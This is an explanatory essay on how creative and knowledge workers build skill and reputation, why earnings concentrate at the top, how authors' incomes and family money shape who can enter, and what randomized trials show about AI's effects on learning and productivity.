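# Building skill and reputation in creative and knowledge work, and whether AI concentrates the rewards at the top

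## How skill and reputation are built, and why a few people earn most

Writers, programmers, illustrators and freelance specialists usually spend years learning the craft, accepting low fees and trying to become known before their work pays well. Many never get past that stage, and in several of these fields a small number of people collect most of the income. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, affects every stage of these careers. Beginners can learn from it, employers can use it for the simple jobs on which beginners used to practise, and its output competes with finished work. The gains might go to incumbents (people already established in a field), to newcomers without a record, or to the companies that own the AI. Most of the economics needed to think about this was developed decades before the technology.

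### Learning on the job

Much professional skill is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down, and people acquire it by watching what succeeds and what fails. According to the essay *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1962 that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from repetition. Beginners therefore need a supply of real, unfamiliar tasks, and someone has to pay while they do them slowly and badly.

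Employers have a reason not to teach skills that are useful anywhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker away. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, firms usually get around it by having juniors bring in money while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, and so recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave.

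AI now does a growing share of that junior work. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models how this changes the bargain. AI takes over the menial tasks that juniors do in exchange for training, but it also makes a fully trained junior more productive. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) gives the example of a law firm where new associates skip the paperwork and start on harder work, so they finish training sooner and the partners profit from them for a shorter time. Whether the firm still gains depends on the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If the ratio is lower, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the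 career path collapse.

A firm that automates junior work keeps the savings, while later generations are harmed by the lost learning. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) therefore finds that a competitive market automates more entry-level work than is good for society. Ide roughly estimates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower long-run US growth per head by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. They leave out any boost AI gives to innovation and assume that entry-level tasks teach something, which some surely do not. AI assistants could offset part of the loss by providing expertise to people who learned too little early on, but they could also give beginners less reason to learn.

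### Reputation, and what a stranger can use instead

People can earn money from a skill only once a buyer believes they have it. A client who commissions a program or an illustration is paying for something that does not exist yet, so the client has to rely on the person's reputation. Reputation is what buyers, employers or peers believe about someone's ability, based on past work they can see or have heard of.

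Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains why a good reputation commands a higher price. Suppose a careful illustration takes $400 worth of an illustrator's time and a careless one $250. At a price of $400, careful work earns no profit, so the illustrator gains $150 from one careless job and has little to lose when clients find out. At $450, carelessness still gains an extra $150 once, but each job lost afterward costs the illustrator $50 in profit, so four lost jobs leave the illustrator worse off. The premium keeps quality up and also repays the seller for building the reputation. That investment comes early, usually as low-paid or unpaid work, and not everyone can afford it.

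A track record also helps audiences judge how good a performer is likely to be. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) summarizes a model by the economist Glenn MacDonald in which performers differ only in how likely each show is to go well, and those who perform badly leave. Audiences therefore have good reason to expect more from a performer with a few successes than from an unknown, and to pay more, even though some unknowns are just as good.

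Those unknowns need some other way to stand out. A signal is something visible, such as a tailored application, that is easier for an able person to produce and so tells a stranger about ability. The classic account is by Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, who was writing about people who look for work too seldom to build up a reputation for honesty in what they tell employers. Spence's example is education, and with one set of numbers the argument runs like this:

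1. Half of all applicants would produce work worth 1 to an employer, and half would produce work worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart and, with nothing else to go on, offers everyone the average, 1.5.
2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this example adds nothing to their output. Each unit costs a less able applicant 1 and an able applicant 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.
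3. The employer comes to believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units is able, and pays 2 to those people and 1 to everyone else.
4. A less able applicant who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Going without pays 1, so this applicant goes without. An able applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which beats 1, and gets the education.
5. The employer later observes that educated hires do produce 2 and the others 1. The belief was right, so the employer keeps it for the next round.

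Any requirement between 1 and 2 units gives the same result. At 1 or below, the less able would also find meeting the requirement worthwhile, and at 2 or above, even the able would gain nothing by meeting it.

If a unit of education costs both groups 1, they make the same choice, so education can no longer separate them. If the employer pays 2 to people with 0.8 units, everyone gets 0.8 units, and the employer finds that the educated hires come from both groups. Spence points out that a useless requirement can still survive. If people with 0.4 units earn 1.5 and people without them earn 1, everyone gets the 0.4 units, and the employer learns nothing from it.

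An AI tool that writes a fluent application for anybody moves applications, as a signal, towards this equal-cost case. Whether able people lose out when a signal fails depends on how rare they are. If half the applicants are able, everyone earns a wage of 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 able people kept after paying for education. If only one in ten is able, everyone earns 1.1, and able people are worse off than before. Talented unknowns in a crowded field are in this second position, but incumbents are not, because buyers who can no longer judge people by their applications can still look at who has done good work before.

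### Superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen offered an explanation, the superstar effect, for why the best-known people earn so much more than the merely good. He argued that when one person's work can serve a whole market, small differences in talent or fame turn into large differences in income.

In a simple example, two writers have quality 100 and 95, and 10,000 readers each want one story and value each point of quality at ten cents. At first the writers can only read aloud in halls, and each can serve half the audience. The better writer charges $10 and the other $9.50, so readers are equally happy with either. The writers earn $50,000 and $47,500, a gap about as small as the gap in quality. Then copying becomes free. The better writer can now serve everyone, and wins nearly all the readers by charging a few cents under $10. If the other writer doesn't change price, the better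 writer now earns almost $100,000 and the other almost nothing.

That last condition matters a great deal because the second writer can also copy for free and has every reason to cut the price. If the weaker story costs nothing, no reader will pay more than 50 cents for the better one, and the star earns at most $5,000, a tenth of what the halls brought in. Adler reports a similar example by the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, in which a star who is twice as good as the rival earns no more after copying becomes free than before. So free copying alone can explain why one writer gets the audience, but not why that writer gets rich. Uniform pricing helps the star. A subscriber to a streaming service pays the same whichever song plays, so a lesser musician there cannot compete on price.

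There is good evidence from one industry, entertainment, that larger audiences shifted pay toward the top. Before television, a successful American entertainer played to a few hundred people, and a local station multiplied that audience about tenfold. Early stations had to film close to their antennas, and they opened at different times under a government plan. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, could therefore compare the change in entertainers' pay where a station had opened with the change where none had yet (a difference-in-differences method). When a station opened, the share of local entertainers whose pay reached the top 1% of US wages doubled. The share in mid-paid jobs fell, and total employment of entertainers shrank by about 13%. These changes did not occur in places that were due to get a station but missed out when regulators froze licensing in 1948.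 The local effect also disappeared after the videotape recorder, launched in 1956, let stations broadcast recordings made elsewhere.

Koenig told the American Economic Association that superstar effects arise only when two mediocre performers can't stand in for one good one. That is true of comedy and novels, and probably much less true of routine programming or stock photographs. Television made it cheap to show one performance to many people. Text, images and code already cost almost nothing to copy long before generative AI, so Rosen's mechanism was already at work in these fields. AI instead cuts the cost of making new work, which adds competitors and may change how far apart they are in quality.

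### Fame without better talent

Adler disagrees with Rosen about where stars come from. In Adler's theory, first published in 1985, many artists are good enough to be stars. People enjoy an artist's work more as they learn more about it, which they do by talking with friends and reading the press. Both are easier when the artist is popular, so people prefer artists who are already popular. When one of several equally talented artists gets a few more followers by luck, that lead attracts more. Publicity can replace luck, as when authors buy copies of their own books to push them onto the bestseller list.

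An equally good rival can't win over the star's readers by charging less, because the rival can't offer them as many fellow readers. The star therefore keeps both the audience and the high price. Because people have spent more time on the star's work, they also enjoy it more and conclude that the star is better, which makes the star's higher rank look deserved.

It is hard to settle the disagreement with ordinary sales figures, because they don't show who else might have succeeded. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) therefore created several separate markets for the same songs and compared the results. Their website, the Music Lab, let 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site popular with American teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands for free. The researchers assigned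 visitors at random. A fifth saw only the names of bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

A song's popularity among the visitors who saw no counts, and so chose independently, served as a measure of its quality. Each of the two experiments had about 700 people per world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top.

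Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all songs have equal shares of the downloads, to 1, when one song has them all. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and the ranked list made them more unequal still. The most successful songs also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts reports that the song "Lockdown", 26th in quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only an even chance of finishing among the five most successful.

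This is strong evidence for cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely, whatever the quality of the work. The worlds had the same songs and interchangeable visitors, so the differences between them came from early choices that later visitors copied. Quality ruled out the extreme outcomes, but chance decided much of the rest, so the result falls between Rosen's and Adler's accounts.

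The experiment is only indirect evidence about real incomes. The songs were free, the typical visitor listened to one and downloaded none, and no band's living was at stake. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the displayed popularity rankings so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. Online shops and freelance platforms display similar information, such as sales ranks, reviews and counts of past jobs.

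### Three kinds of concentration

People who say that AI "concentrates the rewards" can mean three different things. The first is that the top earners in a field receive more of its income. This is usually measured by a top share, the part of all income or wealth that goes to a stated top group, such as the top tenth. The second is that owners receive more of national income and workers less. Economists measure this with the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. The third is that household wealth becomes more concentrated. This is also measured by a top share, but of what families own, including shares in companies, rather than what they earn in a year.

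Income inequality among workers, workers' share of a field's income, and the concentration of household wealth can move separately. If ten illustrators each earn $50,000, the top tenth, one person, has 10% of the illustrators' income. Suppose AI image tools then reduce each illustrator's income to $30,000, and the $200,000 they lose goes to the owners of the company that sells the tools. The top share among illustrators is still 10%, but workers' share of the income from illustration has dropped from 100% to 60%. Household wealth becomes more concentrated if one founder holds the company's shares, but it may hardly change if ordinary workers' pension funds hold them. Data on illustrators' earnings alone would show no rise in inequality in either case.

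### What AI might do: three hypotheses

The theories support three expectations about AI, and more than one could be right. For example, a newcomer might learn faster with AI but still find nobody willing to look at their work.

The catch-up hypothesis is that AI helps newcomers catch up with incumbents. AI gives beginners some of the expertise that used to take years to acquire, and it may raise the output of weaker workers more than that of stronger ones, an effect known as skill compression. If so, newcomers' earnings should rise relative to incumbents', and the share of earnings going to the top of a field should fall. But a smaller gap in skill may not lead to a smaller gap in earnings. In Rosen's example, if the weaker writer improves from 95 to 99 and readers all still choose the writer rated 100, the weaker writer gains no readers.

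According to the blocked-route hypothesis, AI blocks the ways newcomers become known. Employers automate the tasks on which juniors learned, clients can no longer judge applicants by their applications, and buyers faced with much more new work rely more on names they recognize. The evidence for this would be that newcomers, including able ones, get fewer first jobs and first clients, while incumbents do as well as before or better. Cumulative advantage would then turn a missed start into a lasting loss, and the top earners' share of the field's income would rise.

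The owner-gains hypothesis is that AI lowers the return to skill for all workers, including established ones, while the owners of AI gain. If anyone with the right tool can produce acceptable work, buyers may treat workers as interchangeable and choose among them by price, which economists call the commoditization of labour. Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence both that skilled workers, including established ones, earn less and that owners receive a larger share of income. Falling fees alone would not be enough, because the savings could go to customers as lower prices, particularly if AI companies compete hard.

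## Who can afford the early years: authors' earnings and family money

An author usually writes a first book before anyone pays for it, and may write several before earning a living from writing. Until then, the author needs another way to pay the rent. UK researchers have surveyed authors' earnings since 2006 and found that writing already paid badly before generative AI arrived.

### What authors earn

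The UK surveys cover members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for writers when others reuse their work. The latest, *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022), focuses on people who spend at least half their working time writing. Their median earnings from self-employed writing were £7,000 in the 2020/21 tax year. In 2021 prices, the median was £17,608 in the 2006 survey, £12,455 in 2014 and £11,329 in 2018. The pandemic accounts for only part of the last drop, because the median had already fallen to about £8,200 in 2019/20.

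The share of these authors who got all their personal income from writing fell from 40% in 2006 to 28% in 2018 and 19% in 2022. The median income of those who still did was £16,000 in 2022, about half the 2018 figure after adjusting for inflation.

About 60,000 authors received the 2022 survey and 2,759 responded, fewer than 5%. Only 1,104 gave their writing earnings for the latest year. Each survey reached different people, so some of the change may reflect who chose to answer. But the median fell in every survey, and by 60% overall, so the type of respondent would have to have changed a lot to account for the whole decline.

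The American trend is less clear. Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023) covers a survey of 5,699 published authors by the Authors Guild, a professional association. Their median income in 2022 was $2,000 from books and $5,000 from all writing-related work. For full-time authors, the Authors Guild reports medians of $10,000 and $20,000. Publishers Weekly says that book income had risen 9% since 2018 after inflation, but the Authors Guild had earlier reported a higher median, $3,100, for 2017. Both statements can be true only if they compare different groups of authors.

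The Guild's best-known finding, a 42% fall in authors' income between 2009 and 2017, has a similar weakness. Publishers Weekly's *New Guild Report Finds More Declines in Author Earnings* notes that a Guild spokesperson acknowledged that the surveys had drawn on different pools of respondents. Locus' *Author Income Survey* (2019) adds that a quarter of the respondents behind the 2017 figure had no income from writing. The median income for "authors" therefore depends heavily on how many occasional writers a survey reaches.

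A newer survey of authors who publish their own books, *2025 Indie Author Survey Results* (Wolman, 2025), drew 1,346 responses, which Wolman says skew toward serious, prolific authors. Even so, 44% earned $100 a month or less, while 8% earned more than $10,000 a month, according to *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says* (Breed). Breed notes that these figures don't account for advertising spending or how many books each author had out.

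The top authors' share of earnings is also easy to misread. Thomas and colleagues report that the top tenth of UK authors earn 47% of the total, but this counts income from every source. Nearly a fifth of respondents were academics, whose median income was about £47,000, so a professor who writes an occasional article can count as a high-earning author. CREATe, the Glasgow research centre behind the surveys, put the top tenth's share of earnings in the profession at about 70% in 2018. The difference comes from a change of measure, so it doesn't show that earnings from writing became more equal.

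The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, gives a more consistent comparison. Among authors who spend at least half their time writing, the coefficient for self-employed writing income was 0.63 in 2004/05 and has stayed close to 0.7 since 2012/13. Over that later period, their median writing income fell by 44% after inflation, while inequality changed little. In this profession, a high top share and low pay for beginners both existed well before AI.

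### Partners, second jobs and parents

Authors who spend at least half their time writing had a median household income of £45,000 in 2020/21. Writing contributed about 16% of household income, and the author's total income, including any other job, made up a little under half. Other members of the household brought in the rest, which Thomas and colleagues call the household subsidy. This subsidy also evens out incomes. In 2018, according to CREATe, the top tenth of these authors' households received about 40% of the group's household income, far less than the top tenth's share of earnings in the profession.

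Thomas and colleagues found that women, Black and mixed-race authors, and the youngest and oldest authors earned less from writing and were also less likely to have this household support. Publishers' advances can help because authors receive them before the book sells, but almost half of the authors surveyed had never had one.

These surveys cover people who got far enough to join a writers' organization, so they miss anyone who gave up after one unpublished novel or never started. They show that many authors who kept going have a partner or a second job to rely on, but not how many people failed to become authors because they had neither.

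Census data suit that question better because they include people who took up other work. The economist Karol Borowiecki used US census records going back to 1850 to compare artists, musicians, authors and actors with people in other fields. According to Artnet News' *Do You Come From a Wealthy Family?*, Borowiecki found that each additional $10,000 of family income made a person about 2% more likely to enter a creative occupation.

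This effect is modest. If each additional $10,000 raises the likelihood by 2%, a family with $100,000 more would be about 22% more likely to produce an artist. Artnet News also says that a family income of $100,000 makes a creative career twice as likely, which can't follow from the 2% figure. The income measured may also not be the parents'. A census generally records people in the household where they currently live, and for an adult who has left home, that household's income may come from a partner.

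In older US data reported by Createquity, a site about arts research, artists were also 70% more likely to have a mother who had attended college (55.9% against 32.6%). But college-educated parents may pass on contacts, confidence and a taste for books as well as money, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of being able to afford the early years.

### Who pays to discover talent

Money can also determine whose talent gets noticed. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, models an industry in which talent is revealed only on the job, and then to everyone. An employer who hires a newcomer bears the risk but can't keep the gains. If a publisher signs an unknown author who turns out to be brilliant, rival publishers will bid up the price of the second book. This resembles Becker's training problem, with talent in place of skill. A contract that tied the author to the first publisher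 at a beginner's fee would solve it, but Terviö assumes that workers can neither commit themselves to such contracts nor pay for the trial themselves.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose publishers bring out a fixed number of books a year and can choose from an unlimited supply of newcomers. Talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each point adds $100 to what a book is worth to its publisher. One book reveals an author's talent, and a career lasts ten books. Anyone can earn the same basic fee in other work.

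First, suppose that newcomers have no savings and can't work for less than the basic fee. The average newcomer has a talent of 50, so a publisher prefers any known author above 50 to a newcomer, and prefers a newcomer to any known author below 50. The rest follows from simple arithmetic:

1. Half of all newcomers turn out to be above 50 and write nine more books. The average newcomer therefore writes 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 books.
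2. One of those 5.5 books is a debut, so debuts make up 1/5.5, or 18%, of all books.
3. Debut authors have an average talent of 50 and authors who were kept have an average of 75. Across all books, mean talent is (1 × 50 + 4.5 × 75)/5.5, or about 70.

Now suppose that newcomers can pay for a trial, for instance by accepting a lower fee or contributing to printing costs. They will do so because a successful debut leads to nine better-paid books. How much they will pay depends on the bar, the talent *t* that an author needs in order to be kept:

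1. A publisher's alternative to a known author is someone exactly at the bar, who earns the basic fee. Competition therefore gives an author of talent *y* an extra *y* − *t* points' worth of pay per book.
2. A newcomer has a (100 − *t*)/100 chance of clearing the bar. Those who clear it earn an average of (100 − *t*)/2 points extra on each of nine books. The trial is therefore worth 9(100 − *t*)²/200 points to a newcomer.
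3. Compared with an author at the bar, a newcomer's debut is on average *t* − 50 points worse. The bar settles where the newcomer's payment just covers this shortfall, so *t* − 50 = 9(100 − *t*)²/200.
4. The solution is a bar of about 76. As a check, a 24% chance of earning an average of 12 extra points on nine books is worth about 26 points, which is also the gap between 76 and 50.
5. The average newcomer now writes 1 + 0.24 × 9 = 3.16 books, so debuts make up 32% of the total. Authors who were kept have an average talent of 88, and mean talent across all books is (50 + 2.16 × 88)/3.16, or about 76.

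No bar gives a higher average than 76. If a publisher always replaces authors whose talent is below 76, the authors published in that slot will average 76 over time, so keeping anyone worse lowers the average.

| | Newcomers cannot pay for a trial | Newcomers can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Talent needed to be kept | 50 | 76 |
| Newcomers who are kept | 50% | 24% |
| Debuts as a share of all books | 18% | 32% |
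| Mean talent | 70 | 76 |
| Extra pay per book for an author of talent 100 | $5,000 | $2,400 |

The best author is equally talented in both markets but earns an extra $5,000 per book in the first, because the publisher's alternative there is much worse. An author of talent 60 earns an extra $1,000 in the first market and would lose the contract in the second. So some of what incumbents earn reflects a shortage of trials rather than of talent. Autor (2026) lists the size of that part as an open question in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, lecture slides for an MIT course.

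Being able to pay both helps and hurts newcomers as a group. In the second market each of them gives up about $2,600 for a debut, and three in four never earn it back. An industry can also be good at discovering talent while discovering it only among people with money. Suppose that only people from well-off families can pay, that there are enough of them to write all the debuts, and that talent is unrelated to family wealth. Mean talent would still be 76, and readers would notice no difference. But poorer newcomers would never get a trial, whereas in the first market they had the same chance as everyone else.

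Some evidence of mediocre incumbents comes from another field, English football management. Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, used four decades of performance data to estimate the ability that experienced hires had already shown. About 40% fell below the hiring threshold that would give the highest average ability in the long run, and more than a fifth were worse than the average recent newcomer. The simple model can't explain that second group, since an employer should prefer a newcomer to them even when newcomers can't pay. Something else, perhaps caution or misjudgement, must also protect people with a record. Still, replacing the mediocre hires with newcomers would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

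Publishing differs from the model in important ways. Editors can read a manuscript before they buy it, so a newcomer's talent is partly visible. Authors often finance their own trial by writing their first book unpaid. Self-publishing means the number of books isn't fixed, although readers' attention still is. One book is also a poor test of talent if luck affects sales as much as it affected downloads in the Music Lab experiment. An author may then need several trials, which makes private money more important.

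### What AI adds to a beginner's budget, and what it takes away

AI makes some parts of the trial cheaper. An author who can't afford an editor can ask a chatbot for comments on a draft, and one who self-publishes can save on proofreading or cover design. In the model, more newcomers can pay for a trial when it costs less.

But most authors probably need money mainly to live on while they write, and many earn it through other work. One respondent to the UK survey wrote that "Journalism keeps me afloat", and another that copywriting seemed to be the only profitable kind of writing. Others listed translation, advertising and teaching among their main sources of income. AI can now do much of the routine copywriting and translation. A beginner who would have paid £1,000 for editing and who earns £600 a month from copywriting would save £1,000 once by using free AI editing, but would lose £3,600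 a year of the income that supports their writing if AI replaced half of their copywriting.

Other sources of support were already weak. CREATe reports that average grants and bursaries for authors who spend at least half their time writing fell from £4,960 in the 2006 survey to £730 in the 2018 one. In the US, *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000* (Novak and byers, 2026) reports on data from the National Writers Union, a trade union. If rates have hardly moved in 26 years, inflation has removed much of their value, and most of that loss happened before AI could write an article.

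The most direct evidence on lost side income comes from a 2025 survey of 258 published UK novelists by Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example through the loss of other work that supports their novels. 85% expected AI to reduce their income in future, and 51% thought it likely to replace their work entirely. The last two figures are forecasts by worried people, so they are weak evidence of what has happened so far.

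The 39% figure is more informative, but it has limits. If the 258 had been a random sample of published novelists, the true share would probably lie within about six percentage points of 39%. But novelists chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance may have been keener to do so. If novelists who had lost income were twice as likely to respond as the others, a true share of 24% would show up as 39%. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person lost, and respondents may blame AI for commissions they would have lost anyway.

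Self-selection can also hide losses, because people who have already left a trade rarely answer its surveys. A survey of published novelists also misses the unpublished beginners who may depend most on side work. The Cambridge survey can establish that about 100 working novelists believe AI has cost them money, and that lost side work is one way this happens. Even if the true share is only 24%, that is a lot of people for a technology that had been in wide use for under three years.

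Copywriting is one of the trades that support novelists. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), which had 573 responses, found that 74% of respondents used generative AI in their work, up from 59% two years earlier, and that 35% were required to use it by a client, colleague or employer. The share who said they would press a button to erase generative AI from the world rose from 45% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. This is good evidence that working conditions and attitudes are changing fast, but these figures don't measure lost commissions.

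Data that don't rely on people's opinions of AI look less alarming. In a 2026 article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, the economist Christos Makridis describes a study of US artistic occupations that used payroll records and household surveys. Makridis ranked the occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, and used the difference-in-differences method to compare how more and less exposed occupations changed after late 2022. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others, and some estimates showed a slight rise. Some results suggested weaker employment growth, but these varied with the method. Hours changed more clearly than earnings, which could mean that people are doing more work for the same pay.

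These results are evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay during the first years of generative AI. They are compatible with the Cambridge survey, though, because an average can hold steady while some people lose work and others gain it. They also provide little evidence about side income, because payroll records leave out freelance commissions and household surveys usually classify people by their main job. If a teacher writing a first novel loses a few hundred pounds a month in copywriting, the loss is unlikely to appear in the figures for writers.

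## Learning with AI: what trials show about speed and skill

A beginner who can afford the early years still has to become good at the work. AI might speed this up by explaining things on demand, or it might do the tasks the beginner would have learned from. Researchers have tested both possibilities in randomized trials, which decide by chance who may use AI so that the groups should otherwise be alike.

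### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

One such trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The researchers recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that run several jobs at once. Programmers often have to learn a new library at work.

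Participants had up to 35 minutes for two exercises. They first wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and asked them to work as fast as possible. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on the same concepts without AI.

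Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the score without AI, though Anthropic describes the AI group as scoring "17% lower". If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the exercises, and fixing them was probably good practice.

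AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. This may understate the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second exercise, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users were clearly faster, but several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, and most of the speed advantage disappeared.

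Some people learned a lot while using AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
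| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI, and took about 23 minutes. The 12 who relied on the AI for answers averaged about 33% and took about 24 minutes. Understanding the code therefore took no extra time on average, although the four people who delegated everything were the fastest. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who already knew more may have asked better questions. The groups also had only two to seven people each, so the trial can't show that telling a beginner to ask questions would close the gap.

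The trial is also weaker evidence about beginners than it seems. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, though they were new to Trio. The quiz came straight after the exercises, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. The trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and many programmers now use AI agents that carry out whole tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because users don't have to stop to compose questions. But as AI gets better at fixing its own errors, employers may care less whether programmers can fix them.

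### Who gains most while using AI

In many other experiments, AI helped the least experienced people most, which is the skill compression that the catch-up hypothesis relies on. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) compared customer-support agents who had an AI assistant with agents at the same company who had not received it yet. The final version of their paper, *Generative AI at Work*, covers 5,172 agents. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

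*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain for novice or lower-skilled agents in that study at 30% to 34%. If a novice resolved two issues an hour and a veteran resolved three, a 32% gain for the novice alone would close almost two-thirds of the gap. The data are from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they show what an early language model could do.

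Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, tested one of the first public versions of ChatGPT on writing tasks done by 444 college-educated professionals. According to Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, the people with ChatGPT worked 40% faster and their work was 18% better, and the gains went mostly to the less skilled.

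Cruces and colleagues ran a newer trial with GPT-4.1 and 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read several documents about a business problem and wrote an email to their boss diagnosing it and proposing a solution. People with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less when neither group had AI, but only 0.14 higher when both did.

Weaker workers may gain more partly because they take more of the AI's advice. In an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the weakest fifth of customer-service agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, while the strongest fifth followed 18%.

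AI often narrows the performance gap between less and more skilled workers, but not always. Cruces and colleagues cite Daniotti and colleagues (2026), who studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones. They also cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which AI business advice improved results for Kenyan entrepreneurs who had been doing well and worsened them for those who had been doing badly. AI may favour the less skilled when its first answer is usable, and the more skilled when someone has to judge it. A support agent usually needs one acceptable reply, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide which of many reasonable suggestions suits the business.

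### Doing better with AI and having learned

A beginner who does as well as a veteran with AI hasn't necessarily learned anything. To find out, researchers have to observe the beginner working without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could do this because the assistant they studied sometimes went down unexpectedly. During these outages, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they had it, so the researchers concluded that the agents had learned something lasting.

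This work was very different from the work in the Trio trial, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Support agents saw suggestions for similar problems day after day, decided whether to use them and found out how customers reacted. The programmers in the Trio trial saw each problem once and could paste in a complete answer. Repetition and feedback may explain why the agents learned, although no trial has tested this directly.

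University students' results were closer to those of the programmers. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports on 55 students who did programming tasks, 29 of them with AI. The AI users got better marks for the tasks, 89% against 69%, but two days later they scored 39% on a recall test, against 52% for the others, and 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of their code, against 4% of the others. Less practice may explain some of the difference in recall, since the students without AI worked almost twice as long on one task. It can't explain much of the gap in the Trio trial, where the two groups took similar amounts of time.

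Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

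How students used the AI mattered here too. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. The 9% handed in better essays than students without AI, but they had no advantage a week later when they wrote without it. As in the Trio trial, students chose how to use the tool, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

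The kind of learning may matter as well. The undergraduates needed to understand and explain facts, and a good explanation helps with that directly, whereas people learn to debug largely by getting stuck. If so, AI could shorten the reading part of training without shortening the practice.

AI can also make people look more skilled than they are. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, and then alone again. People who used the AI scored higher in the middle phase than in the last one, while those who didn't use it scored slightly lower in the middle phase than in the last. An employer who judges a junior by AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate their skill and promote someone who can't yet check what the AI produces.

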